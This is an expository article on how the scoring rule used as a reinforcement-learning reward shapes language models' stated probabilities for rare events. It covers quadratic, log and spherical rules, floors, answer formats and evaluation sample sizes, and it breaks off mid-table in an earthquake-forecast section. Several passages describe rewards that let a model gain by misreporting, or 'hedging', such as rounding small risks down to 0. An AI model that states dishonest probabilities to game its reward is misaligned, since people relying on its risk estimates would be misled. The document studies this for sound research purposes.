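# How the choice of scoring rule used as a reward affects language models' honesty about rare events

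## Scoring rules and stated probabilities in reinforcement learning

Developers train large language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question, and a formula assigns each one a numerical reward. Training then makes the kinds of response that received higher rewards more likely. Researchers now use this method to teach models to state probabilities. The model reads a question, such as whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a ceasefire by a certain date, and answers with a number between 0 and 1. Its reward depends on that number and on whether the event happened.

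Several formulas can be used as the reward. Under each of the standard ones, a model gets the highest average reward by giving its honest probability, but the formulas differ in how much they penalize a wrong one. These differences matter most for rare events, those with a probability of about 1% or less, which include most catastrophes. Suppose someone asks a model for the chance that a particular dam fails this year, and the evidence available to the model supports one in a thousand. The formula used in training may affect whether the model answers 0.001, 0, or 0.02.

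### Paying for a probability

A scoring rule is a formula that computes a score from a stated probability and an outcome. Here the score is used as a reward, so higher is better. In what follows, p is the probability that the forecaster's information supports, q is the probability the forecaster states, and y is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

The obvious reward for a forecaster, the probability they gave to the outcome that happened, can encourage lying. Neyman (2024) gives an example in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. A forecaster believes that tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. On average, reporting these probabilities earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54, while claiming that sun is certain earns 0.7.

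For a yes/no event the scheme pays q if the event happens and 1 − q if it doesn't, and the expected reward is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q.

This is a straight line in q that slopes upward when p is above one half and downward when p is below, so the best report is always 1 or 0. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) set the same result as an exercise, using the absolute error |y − q| as an equivalent penalty. Any event with a probability below one half gets a report of 0, so a dam with a one-in-three chance of failing gets the same report as a dam with a one-in-a-thousand chance. Rewards of this kind are still used. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a recent method that penalises a model by the absolute difference between its confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy, and notes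 that this does not guarantee the model an incentive to be calibrated.

Brier (1950), writing from the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described this problem in weather forecasting. A forecaster may end up "hedging" or "playing the system" by forecasting something other than what he thinks will occur, because predicting the score is often easier than predicting the weather. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, formally define hedging as stating a probability that differs from the one the forecaster believes, and they credit the definition to a 1967 paper by Murphy and Epstein. Rounding a believed probability of 0.001 down to 0 is hedging, and so is raising it to 0.02 to be safe.

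Brier's remedy was to penalise the squared error. As a reward for a single yes/no event, the quadratic rule (also called the Brier score) is −(q − y)². The event happens with probability p and costs (1 − q)²; otherwise the cost is q². Multiplying out,

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

so the expected reward is −(q − p)² − p(1 − p). The second term doesn't contain q, and no choice of report can alter it. The first is zero when q = p and negative everywhere else. Honesty therefore pays best, and a forecaster who states q instead of p gives up (q − p)² on average, the expected loss. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, get the same decomposition in a few lines by adding and subtracting the stated probability inside the square.

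A scoring rule is proper if an honest report maximizes the expected score, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit the first clear statement of this idea to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. They trace the logarithmic rule to Good in 1952 and the spherical rule, which came from psychology, to Roby in 1964.

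The log rule's reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If the model believes an event has probability p and reports q, its expected reward is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope of this function, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p, where the expected reward is highest. The spherical rule divides the naive reward, which is the probability given to what happened, by √(q² + (1 − q)²). The expected reward is then the length of the projection of the belief vector (p, 1 − p) onto the direction of the report vector (q, 1 − q), which is greatest when the two vectors align, at q = p.

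For a forecast of q = 0.02 the three rules pay as follows.

| Rule | Reward | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | −(q − y)² | −0.960 | −0.0004 |
| Log | ln q if y = 1, ln(1 − q) if y = 0 | −3.91 | −0.020 |
| Spherical | q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) if y = 1, (1 − q)/√(q² + (1 − q)²) if y = 0 | 0.020 | 0.9998 |

The rows are not on a common scale, because a proper rule stays proper if you multiply it by a positive number or add a constant. The sign convention also varies, and many papers write these formulas as losses to minimise. Even after rescaling, the rules differ in how heavily they penalise errors around some probabilities relative to others, which their weight functions describe.

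### One training step

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on about 7,000 resolved news questions. Their set-up is fairly representative of the general method. One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before March 1, 2026. The model received the question, a prediction date of December 3, 2025, and summaries of news articles published before that date. It reasoned in text and then wrote a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 inside answer tags.

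A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt gives different responses on different tries. Turtel and colleagues sampled eight responses, called rollouts, for each question, and each rollout ended in its own q. A program scores each rollout against the actual outcome, which is the same for all eight, and subtracts the average of the eight scores to get the rollout's advantage. The update then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

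In an invented example with the quadratic rule, two rollouts state a probability of 0.02, four state 0.05 and two state 0.20. If the event doesn't happen, their rewards are −0.0004, −0.0025 and −0.04, with an average of −0.011 across the eight rollouts. The 0.02 and 0.05 forecasts get advantages of about +0.011 and +0.009, and the 0.20 forecasts get −0.029. If the event does happen, the average reward falls to −0.851, and the advantages change sign and become several times larger, with +0.211 for the 0.20 forecasts and −0.109 for the 0.02 forecasts.

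Most of this research uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm built on comparing rollouts with their own group. The standard version also divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, but Turtel and colleagues drop this step because it can interfere with the incentives of a proper scoring rule. The reward depends only on the final number and the outcome, not on the reasoning or on what the model's evidence supported, so any pressure towards honesty has to come through the outcomes.

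Outcomes are also noisy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) uses the example of a die roll. The correct probability of a six is 1/6, but when a six comes up, a single training step can reward a claim of certainty and punish the correct answer. Under the quadratic rule, certainty would earn 0 on that roll and the correct forecast −0.69. Over many rolls the order reverses, with averages of −0.83 for certainty and −0.14 for 1/6. A proper scoring rule guarantees that the correct probability has the best expected score, but not that it scores best on every step.

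When events are rare, it takes many more questions for the average reward to favour honest probabilities. Suppose a thousand questions each concern an event with a true chance of one in a thousand, and exactly one of the events happens. Under the quadratic rule, a rollout that states 0 earns a millionth of a point more than a rollout that states 0.001 on each of the other 999 questions. On the one remaining question, the honest rollout earns about 0.002 more. Over all thousand questions the honest rollout earns 0.001 more in total, entirely because of that one question. If the training data contain no such case, every training step favours stating 0. Under the log and spherical rules, too, a lower stated probability earns more whenever the event does not occur. The three rules differ in how much less it earns when the event does occur.

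### Forecasting events and judging answers

In the set-up above, the model forecasts whether Russia will sign a ceasefire, which it can't influence. So p depends on the world and the evidence, and the model chooses only q.

Researchers also train models to state confidence in their own answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model answer factual and mathematical questions and then state how likely its answer was to be right. Here y is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Ordinary training for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as knowledge, and admitting ignorance gets no more than an error. This encourages the model to guess and gives it no incentive to say how sure it is. Damani and colleagues subtracted the quadratic penalty from the ordinary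 reward, so the reward also depends on how close the stated confidence is to y.

The model chooses its answer as well as its stated confidence, whereas someone forecasting a ceasefire chooses only the probability. By choosing a different answer, the model changes p. A scoring rule alone would give the maximum reward to an answer that is certain to be wrong if the model stated zero confidence in it, which is why Damani and colleagues keep a reward for correctness. The uncertainty is also of a different kind. Once the model has written its answer to an arithmetic problem, that answer is already right or wrong, and p reflects the limits of what the model knows or can compute.

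Language models usually state high confidence in their own answers, which implies that errors are rare events. A model that states 99.9% confidence in a drug dose is also stating a 0.1% chance that the dose is wrong. All three rules give the same reward for either statement, because replacing the event with its opposite and q with 1 − q leaves the reward unchanged. Moving from 99% to 99.9% confidence cuts the stated chance of error tenfold, just as moving from 1% to 0.1% cuts the stated chance of a disaster.

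### Honesty and calibration

Honesty here means stating the probability that one's own information supports. Calibration is a different property and is much easier to measure. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* defines a forecaster as well calibrated if, in the long run, about 30% of the events assigned a probability of 30% happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so a single forecast can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. Xu (2026) writes in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that a forecast of 0.7 "is calibrated only in aggregate".

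Dawid also notes that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated. The test questions of Turtel and colleagues show that such calibration can be of little use. Of their 965 held-out questions, 28.5% resolved to yes, so a program that always answered 0.285 would have an expected calibration error of zero. This error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, after sorting the forecasts into bins. The program's average squared error would be 0.204. Before any forecasting training, GPT-OSS-120B had a poor calibration error of 0.110 but a better squared error of 0.186. Its probabilities were badly scaled, but they distinguished likelier events from less likely ones, which a constant forecast cannot do.

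Giving the same probability for every question does more harm when the events are rare. Imagine 100,000 questions, of which 10,000 concern events with a 1% chance and 90,000 concern events with a 0.01% chance. About 109 of the events will happen, so a model that answers 0.109% to every question is calibrated. But if the model can tell the two groups apart, it is also dishonest, because it hides the hundredfold difference in probability that a user would most want to know about.

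A model can also report exactly what its evidence supports and still be wrong about the world because it missed an important article. In *AlphaBet*, whose model searches a news archive before it answers, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate this failure from misreporting the evidence. They prove that under a strictly proper rule, the expected shortfall against an ideal forecaster splits into an information gap and a reporting gap. The information gap is the difference between what the whole archive supports and what the material the model gathered supports. The reporting gap is the difference between what the gathered material supports and the number the model states. Hedging and bad judgment both fall in the reporting gap, and a number that is too low looks the same whichever produced it.

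Meteorologists encountered this problem with human forecasters. Brooks and Doswell (1996), summarising earlier work by Murphy, call the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own best judgment "consistency" and the match between forecasts and observations "quality". They add that they could not assess consistency in their study. Records of forecasts and outcomes don't include the forecasters' private judgments. Experimenters who want to measure a language model's honesty need a way to estimate p independently, such as using an event whose probability they set themselves.

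In everyday speech, "hedging" often also refers to abstaining, where a model declines to give a number, and to vagueness, where it calls a dam failure "very unlikely." Neither response states a q that could differ from p, so a scoring rule cannot score it. Trainers have to decide separately what reward to give such responses. Turtel and colleagues gave any answer without a readable number a fixed penalty, −1 under the quadratic rule and −8 under the log rule, chosen so that such an answer never scored higher than the worst valid forecast.

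## What each rule charges for errors near zero

A rule's weight function shows how fast the expected loss grows as the stated probability q moves away from the supported probability p, and where between 0 and 1 it grows fastest. It also explains how a strictly proper reward can still give a model almost no benefit for stating 0.001 instead of 0.

### Weight functions

Write G(p) for the expected reward of an honest forecaster who believes p. For the quadratic rule this is −p(1 − p). If the forecaster states some fixed q instead, the expected reward is a straight line in p, because it averages the same two rewards with weights p and 1 − p. The line touches the curve G at p = q, where the report is honest, and it can't rise above the curve anywhere, because then a dishonest report would pay better than an honest one. So it is the tangent to G at q, and the expected loss is the gap between the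 curve and the tangent at p:

G(p) − G(q) − (p − q)G′(q).

*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) attributes this result to Savage's work of 1971. As q changes, the gap changes at the rate (q − p)G″(q). The second derivative G″ is the weight function w, and Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, build their whole account of proper rules on it. Adding up the slope from the honest report to the stated one gives

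expected loss = ∫ (t − p) w(t) dt, from t = p to t = q.

For the quadratic rule, w is 2 everywhere, so the integral is (q − p)², as before. For the log rule, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), so w(p) = G″(p) = 1/(p(1 − p)). For the spherical rule, G(p) = √(p² + (1 − p)²), so w(p) = (p² + (1 − p)²)^(−3/2).

Since the rules aren't on a common scale, the table also gives each rule's weight relative to its own value at 0.5.

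| Rule | w(q) | Relative weight at 0.1 | At 0.01 | At 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1/(q(1 − q)) | 2.8 | 25 | 250 |
| Quadratic | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spherical | (q² + (1 − q)²)^(−3/2) | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The spherical rule gives rare events the least weight, about a third as much near zero as at 0.5. The log rule's weight grows without limit as q approaches zero. Buja and colleagues show that boosting, a method of building classifiers, implicitly uses an even steeper proper rule. Its weight is (q(1 − q))^(−3/2), which at 0.001 is about 4,000 times its value at 0.5.

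A theorem that Schervish published in 1989 gives these numbers a practical meaning, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) counts it among the earliest useful interpretations of what a miscalibration score measures. Suppose a town below a dam evacuates whenever the stated risk of failure reaches some threshold c. If a needless evacuation carries a loss of c and a missed failure a loss of 1 − c, evacuating has the lower expected loss exactly when p is above c. Reporting q instead of p changes the town's decision only if c lies between the two, and the wrong decision then adds |p − c| to the expected loss. If many towns have different thresholds, with w(c) as the density of towns at c, the integral above is the total expected loss that the misreport adds across them.

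Each proper scoring rule corresponds to a population of decision-makers, each of whom acts when the probability of an event exceeds a certain threshold. Under the quadratic rule, these thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so only one in a hundred is below 1%. A town for which a missed failure is 999 times as bad as a needless evacuation has a threshold of 0.001. The quadratic rule gives such towns the same weight as towns that would wait for even odds, while the log rule gives them 250 times as much weight.

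These differences would not matter for a forecaster who always stated p, since the loss would be zero under every rule. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) discusses Savage's remark that any grounds for choosing among the rules must come from "departures of actual subjects from the ideal". Language models in training constantly depart from the ideal, and the rule's weights determine which departures it penalizes most.

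### A one-in-a-thousand event

The table shows the expected loss from reporting various probabilities when the evidence supports p = 0.001. For comparison, the last row shows the loss from a moderate error on an even-odds question.

| Report | Log | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.00036 | 0.00019 |
| 0.01 | 0.0067 | 0.000081 | 0.000041 |
| 0.001 (honest) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
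| 0.0001 | 0.0014 | 0.00000081 | 0.00000041 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 |
| 0.4, when 0.5 is right | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.014 |

The columns are on different scales, so penalties are comparable only within a column. Under the quadratic rule, the penalty for stating 0.4 for an even chance is about 120 times the penalty for stating 1% for a one-in-a-thousand risk, and 10,000 times the penalty for calling that risk impossible. Under the spherical rule, the two ratios are about 330 and 27,000. Under the log rule, the penalty for stating 0.4 is only three times the penalty for stating 1%. A model trained on the quadratic rule loses as little by calling the one-in-a-thousand event impossible as by stating 0.501 for a fair coin, and outside incentives of almost any size can outweigh that loss.

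Training batches usually mix questions about rare events with questions about more uncertain ones. Suppose a batch has 990 questions about one-in-a-thousand events and ten about events with even odds. Under the quadratic rule, stating 0 on all 990 lowers the model's total expected reward by 0.00099, about a tenth of what it loses by stating 0.4 on one of the even-odds questions. Under the log rule, stating 0.0001 on all 990 lowers it by about 1.4, which is 68 times the loss from the same even-odds error. The choice of rule therefore determines whether the model gains more from correcting the 990 rare-event answers or the single even-odds answer.

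The relative weight of 250 somewhat exaggerates the log rule's advantage because it applies only to small errors around 0.001. Buja and colleagues approximate the loss from such errors as ½w(p)(q − p)². At q = 0.01, this approximation gives a log loss of 0.04, six times the true figure, because the weight falls from about 1,000 at 0.001 to about 100 at 0.01. Relative to the even-odds error, the log rule penalizes a report of 0.01 about 40 times as heavily as the quadratic rule does.

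The table also illustrates Waghmare and Ziegel's point that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters in different orders even with unlimited data. Suppose one forecaster calls every one-in-a-thousand event impossible, and another gives each a 1% chance. Under the quadratic and spherical rules, the second forecaster's expected loss above the minimum is about 80 times the first's. Under the log rule, the first forecaster's expected loss is infinite, so the second ranks higher.

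### Overstating and understating a risk

The log rule penalises understating a risk more than overstating it, as people often say, but only under some measures of the error.

The log rule penalizes understating a small risk more than overstating it by the same absolute amount. Machete proves that when two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, the log rule gives the better expected score to the one with higher entropy, meaning the one closer to even odds. For a small risk, this is the overstatement. When p = 0.001, reporting 0.0019 instead of the true probability raises the expected log loss by 0.00026, while reporting 0.0001 raises it by 0.0014, more than five times as much. The quadratic rule penalizes both errors equally. Machete also proves that the spherical rule penalizes the overstatement more, but this close to zero the two spherical losses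 differ by less than half a percent.

The log rule penalizes overstating a small probability more than understating it by the same factor. If the right probability is 0.001, the expected penalty is 0.0067 for a report ten times too high and 0.0014 for one ten times too low. For any small probability p, the penalty is about p(k − 1 − ln k) for stating kp and about p(1/k − 1 + ln k) for stating p/k. The first is larger for every k above 1. The two penalties are 0.31p and 0.19p at k = 2, and 94p and 3.6p at k = 100. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.001 would expect to lose as much by stating 1% as by stating one in 2.3 million.

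Under the log rule, overstating a probability of 0.001 tenfold loses more on average than understating it tenfold. Over a thousand questions with this probability, about one event happens. Compared with stating 0.001, a forecaster who states 0.0001 loses 2.3 on that event and gains a total of 0.9 on the 999 that don't happen, for a net loss of 1.4. A forecaster who states 0.01 gains 2.3 on the event but loses 9.0 in small amounts on the rest, for a net loss of 6.7. The impression that the log rule penalizes understatement more probably comes from looking only at the penalty when the event happens.

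The other two rules are even more lopsided. Both penalize a tenfold overstatement about a hundred times as much as a tenfold understatement, because an understatement can be off by at most 0.001. Of the three, the log rule comes closest to treating proportional errors evenly, and proportional errors are usually what matter for a catastrophe. For example, a dam owner who is told that the chance of failure is one in ten thousand, when it is one in a thousand, underestimates the expected damage tenfold.

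These asymmetries give the model no incentive to misreport p, since the expected loss is still lowest at q = p. They matter when the model can't state p exactly.

### Floors and answer formats

An infinite penalty is unusable in training. If one rollout in a group gives the event a probability of 0 and the event happens, its log reward is minus infinity. The group average is then minus infinity too, and the trainer can't compute an advantage for any of the rollouts. Trainers therefore set a minimum for the log reward. In their log-reward experiments, Ye and colleagues raised any probability below 0.001 for the actual outcome to 0.001, so the reward ranged from about −6.91 to 0. Their main experiments used the quadratic rule, which needs no minimum.

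Ye and colleagues also prove that the floored reward isn't proper. Suppose the true risk is 0.0005. If the event happens, an honest report and a report of 0 both earn ln 0.001. If it doesn't happen, the report of 0 earns 0 and the honest report earns slightly less. Reporting 0 therefore earns about 0.0005 more on average.

Their proof covers risks below the floor, but stating 0 also earns the best expected score for risks somewhat above it. Suppose the floor is 0.001 and the true risk is p. Compared with a model that states p, a model that states 0 loses p ln(p/0.001) on average, because its score when the event happens is ln 0.001 instead of ln p. It gains about p on average because it receives no penalty when the event doesn't happen. The gain exceeds the loss when ln(p/0.001) is below 1, or when p is below about 0.0027. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by stating 0 for both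 a one-in-a-million risk and a one-in-400 risk.

The effect of the floor depends on where it sits in the formula. A trainer could instead raise any report below 0.001 to 0.001 before scoring it, whether or not the event happens. All reports from 0 to 0.001 then earn the same reward. The reward is still proper, because no report has a higher expected reward than the honest one, but it is no longer strictly proper, because for a risk in that range other reports do equally well. The model therefore has no incentive to report a one-in-a-million risk differently from a one-in-a-thousand risk.

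The answer format can set its own floor. If the model must answer in whole percentages, it has to report a one-in-a-thousand risk as either 0 or 0.01. As the table above shows, the better choice is 0 under the quadratic and spherical rules and 0.01 under an unfloored log rule. Under that log rule, 0.01 is still the better choice for a one-in-a-million risk, because reporting 0 risks an infinite penalty. The choice of reward can therefore determine whether a model rounds a rare risk down to 0 or up to 1%, even when its beliefs are the same. Allowing more decimal places doesn't remove the problem but moves it to smaller probabilities.

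Some systems set the floor much higher. BLF, a forecasting system that Ye and colleagues adapted as a baseline, keeps its answers to yes/no questions between 0.05 and 0.95. Its lowest possible answer overstates a one-in-a-thousand risk fiftyfold, but this adds only 0.0024 to the expected quadratic loss. Someone who judged the system by its average quadratic score on a mixed set of questions could easily miss the error.

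### Questions with several outcomes

Many forecasting questions have more than two possible answers, such as which of eight candidates will win an election. In Ye and colleagues' training data, 645 of the 1,028 events had multiple options, and the events averaged 5.5 possible outcomes. Small probabilities are common in such questions because a few leading options account for most of the probability.

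With three or more outcomes, the log rule is the only proper rule that is local, meaning that the reward depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) credits the proof to Bernardo (1979). Locality is why developers use the log rule in pretraining, where a language model learns to predict text. The number of possible texts is enormous, and a local rule needs only the probability of the one that occurs.

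Quadratic and spherical scores also depend on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the outcomes that didn't happen. Suppose a dam can come through the year undamaged, develop a repairable leak, or fail. Forecast A gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.99, 0 and 0.01, and forecast B gives them 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001. If the dam fails, A scores −4.6 under the log rule and B scores −6.9. The quadratic rule sums the squared errors over all three outcomes, so A scores −1.96 and B scores −1.52. B scores better even though it gave failure a tenth of the probability that A did, because A's 0.99 on no damage produces a larger squared error than B's 0.6 and 0.399 combined.

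Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, calls a rule "implausible" if it allows such reversals however large the ratio between the two probabilities, and shows that the quadratic and spherical families both do. Du grants that locality alone doesn't settle which rule is better. Honesty still earns the best expected score under the quadratic rule, and there is some reason to penalize A for having ruled out a leak. But the reversal matters more when the score is a reward than when it only ranks forecasters. If A and B are two rollouts from the same group, the update after the failure makes B's kind of answer more likely. A model can learn to stop neglecting disasters only from the occasional disaster in its training data, and under these rules that example can train it in the wrong direction.

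Shao and colleagues encountered the weakness of the bounded rules when they used them to train language models with label smoothing, a technique that leaves a little probability on every alternative. In their worked example there are 100 possible labels, and the target puts 0.901 on one and 0.001 on each of the other 99. A model that puts all its probability on the most likely label has an expected log score of minus infinity. Its expected quadratic score is 0.8020, compared with 0.8119 for matching the target exactly, and its expected spherical score is 0.9010, compared with 0.9011. The spherical score depends only on the direction of the report vector, and the 99 small components barely change that direction, even though together they hold almost 10% of the probability.

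Shao and colleagues fixed this by adding a log penalty only for labels whose stated probability fell below 0.001. The combined rule remained strictly proper because the target probabilities never fell below that level, so an honest model never incurred the extra penalty. A trainer could use this method for rare events only if they knew in advance how small the true probabilities can be.

### Rewarding the search for evidence

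A forecaster can also answer poorly because they stopped investigating too early. Neyman develops an "incentivization index" in the thesis chapter on incentives for precise forecasts. The index compares scoring rules by how precise a forecaster's answers become when gathering information takes effort.

The number of observations a forecaster makes depends on the scoring rule's weight function, w. Suppose the forecaster can repeatedly observe an event with an unknown probability p, and each observation subtracts a fixed amount from its reward. After n observations, the variance of the estimate is about p(1 − p)/n, and one more observation reduces it by about p(1 − p)/n². The expected loss is about half the weight times the variance, so the next observation reduces the expected loss by roughly ½w(p)p(1 − p)/n². The forecaster stops when this reduction falls to the amount subtracted per observation,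 which happens when n is proportional to √(w(p)p(1 − p)).

Under the log rule, w(p)p(1 − p) equals 1 for every p, so the forecaster has an incentive to collect the same number of observations whether the event is likely or rare. If the rewards are scaled so that this number is 100,000 under each rule at p = 0.5, then at p = 0.001 it is still 100,000 under the log rule, but about 6,300 under the quadratic rule and 3,800 under the spherical rule. Those samples would contain about 100, six and four events respectively, and the typical error in the estimate would be 10%, 40% and 52% of the true risk.

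Neyman's index averages the remaining error over all values of p, so a rule can do well on it and still give little reward for work on rare events. The index also assumes a penalty for gathering information. The model that Ye and colleagues trained can make up to 200 tool calls for each forecast date, and its reward doesn't penalise them. The index is more relevant to rewards that penalise long reasoning or heavy tool use. With such a penalty, a quadratic reward would give a model good reason to stop researching an unlikely catastrophe almost at once.

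### Should the penalty have a limit?

Forecasters have argued for decades about whether the penalty for a single error should be unlimited. In a 1998 paper that Shao and colleagues cite, Selten criticised the log rule as unbounded and too sensitive to small changes in the forecast. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a probability of one in 100,000 and another one in a million, their log rewards differ by 2.3, though their forecasts differed by only nine in a million. That gap might decide which forecaster ranks higher, even if both were also scored on a hundred ordinary questions.

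Mistakes in the data make this objection stronger, because the log rule's sensitivity to rare events also makes it sensitive to rare recording errors. Suppose a model forecasts events with a true chance of one in a million, but the records wrongly show one in a thousand as having happened. Every proper rule then gives the highest average reward for reporting about 0.001, since that is the frequency in the records. A model that honestly reports one in a million loses an average of 0.006 per question relative to that report under the log rule, but only 0.000001 under the quadratic rule.

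Buja and colleagues also worry about the log rule's "heavy reliance on extreme probability estimates". A model too simple to fit the whole range will be inaccurate somewhere, and because the log rule puts so much weight near 0 and 1, the model can end up fitting badly at both ends. They expect this mostly with simple models such as linear ones. Large language models are far more flexible, so this is probably less of a concern for them.

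One argument for an unlimited penalty is that bounded rules barely distinguish between forecasters who gave a disaster very different small probabilities. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who gave the disaster a probability of one in a thousand loses 0.998 when it happens, and one who gave it one in a billion loses 1.000, though the first probability is a million times the second. Under the log rule, each further tenfold drop in the probability adds 2.3 to the loss, without limit. Du adds that log scores have a direct meaning. The difference between two forecasters' total scores is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to everything that happened, which is the quantity a statistician would use to judge between them. Du recommends always including the log score when evaluating forecasts, but doesn't ask people to abandon the other rules.

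The options for training differ less than this dispute suggests, because a log reward with a floor is already a bounded rule. It keeps the steep weights above the floor but is no longer proper near it. A proper rule can also combine a limited penalty with extra weight near zero. Buja and colleagues describe a "Beta family" of rules, some of which researchers have since tried as rewards. One member, between the log and quadratic rules, has 16 times as much weight at 0.001 as at 0.5 and a largest possible penalty of about 1.57.

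## Telling good small-probability forecasts from bad ones

The expected losses in the previous section are averages over an endless run of outcomes. An evaluator has only a limited number, and when the events are rare, almost all of those outcomes are non-events. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) stresses that a Brier score is itself a random variable, so in a small sample even perfect predictions can, by chance, score worse than expected. A score can therefore reveal that a small probability is wrong only if the error's effect on the score is large enough to distinguish from this noise.

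### How many outcomes a comparison needs

Suppose two models forecast a long series of independent events, each with probability p. One model always states 0.001 and the other always states 0.01. Under the log rule, the first model's score minus the second's is +0.00905 when the event doesn't happen and −2.303 when it does. Under the quadratic rule, the differences are +0.000099 and −0.0179.

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, give the mean and variance of such a difference. If Δ₀ is its value when nothing happens and Δ₁ its value when the event occurs, then

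mean = Δ₀ + p(Δ₁ − Δ₀), standard deviation = √(p(1 − p)) × |Δ₁ − Δ₀|.

The standard error of the average over n outcomes is the standard deviation divided by √n. The expected gap therefore reaches two standard errors when n = (2 × standard deviation / mean)².

| Right probability | Rule | Mean difference | Standard deviation | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Log | 0.0067 | 0.073 | 470 |
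| 0.001 | Quadratic | 0.000081 | 0.00057 | 200 |
| 0.01 | Log | −0.014 | 0.23 | 1,070 |
| 0.01 | Quadratic | −0.000081 | 0.0018 | 1,950 |

The quadratic rule needs fewer outcomes than the log rule to expose a model that overstates the risk, but more to expose one that understates it. The spherical rule needs almost the same numbers as the quadratic, about 200 for overstatement and 1,970 for understatement. Machete proves that the quadratic rule penalizes equal errors equally, so the mean difference in quadratic score is the same size in both directions. But the scores vary more from outcome to outcome when the events are more frequent, so exposing understatement takes about ten times as many outcomes.

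In this example every event has the same probability, so the rules use the same information from the data, the number of events that happened. They differ in their break-even frequency, above which a forecast of 0.01 scores better than one of 0.001, and below which it scores worse. This frequency is 0.55% for the quadratic rule, halfway between the two forecasts, and 0.39% for the log rule. A higher break-even frequency makes 0.001 easier to confirm and 0.01 harder.

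These sample sizes rest on a normal approximation, which is rough with so few events. Under that approximation, a gap of two standard errors gives the right forecast the better score about 98% of the time. But if p is 0.001, 62% of samples of 470 outcomes contain no event, and by an exact calculation the right forecast scores better under the log rule only 92% of the time. With 200 outcomes, a forecast of 0.001 scores better than one of 0.01 under the quadratic rule whenever at most one event happens. That occurs 98% of the time if p is 0.001, but also 40% of the time if p is 0.01, so an evaluator who stopped at 200 outcomes could easily approve a model that understates the risk tenfold.

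Catching a model that states 0 for a one-in-a-thousand event takes even longer. Under the quadratic rule, the gap in average score between forecasts of 0 and 0.001 reaches two standard errors only after about 16,000 outcomes. Under a log rule with no floor, a single event is enough because it gives the forecast of 0 an infinite penalty, and 3,000 outcomes give a 95% chance of at least one event.

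Real test sets also contain ordinary questions, which add noise. Suppose a test set has 1,000 questions about one-in-a-thousand events and 100 with even odds. On the even-odds questions, the model that is right about the rare events always states 0.55 and the other always states 0.45. Their errors are equally large, so on average neither gains an advantage from these questions. Under the quadratic rule, the better model's expected lead over the whole set is 0.081 points, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The evaluator would need about 610 times as many questions of both kinds for the lead to reach two standard errors. Under the log rule, the expected lead is 6.7 points, with a standard deviation of 3.1, so it already exceeds two standard errors. The log rule also does far better if the right probability for the rare events is 0.01, with an expected lead of 1.9 standard errors, compared with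 0.08 under the quadratic rule.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem from 1933, explains this advantage. As Du noted, the difference in log scores measures a ratio of probabilities, and the most powerful test between two forecasts uses that same ratio if one of them is exactly right. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) use the lemma to explain why, to their surprise, scores designed to emphasise extreme outcomes generally had no more power than the plain log score to separate forecasts in their simulations. The lemma doesn't cover the usual case in which both forecasts are wrong, although small departures from its assumptions reduce the test's power only slightly.

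### Earthquake forecasts

Serafini and colleagues studied how to rank earthquake forecasts for the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international project that tests forecasts against later earthquakes. Forecasters divide a region into small areas, called bins, and state the probability of at least one earthquake in each over a fixed period. In the simplest test, Serafini and colleagues compared two forecasts, 0.001 and a third of that, for 10,000 bins with the same true probability. They chose 0.001 because it was close to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, in central Italy, just before one struck there in 2009.

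They stated a preference only when a confidence interval for the expected score difference excluded zero. They tested the quadratic score, the log score and the "parimutuel gambling score", which treats forecasters as gamblers who share a pot. Seismologists had already used this last score to rank forecasts. They used it to compare each forecast separately with a reference forecast of 0.005.

| True probability | Score | No preference | Right preference | Wrong preference |
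|---|---|---|---|---|
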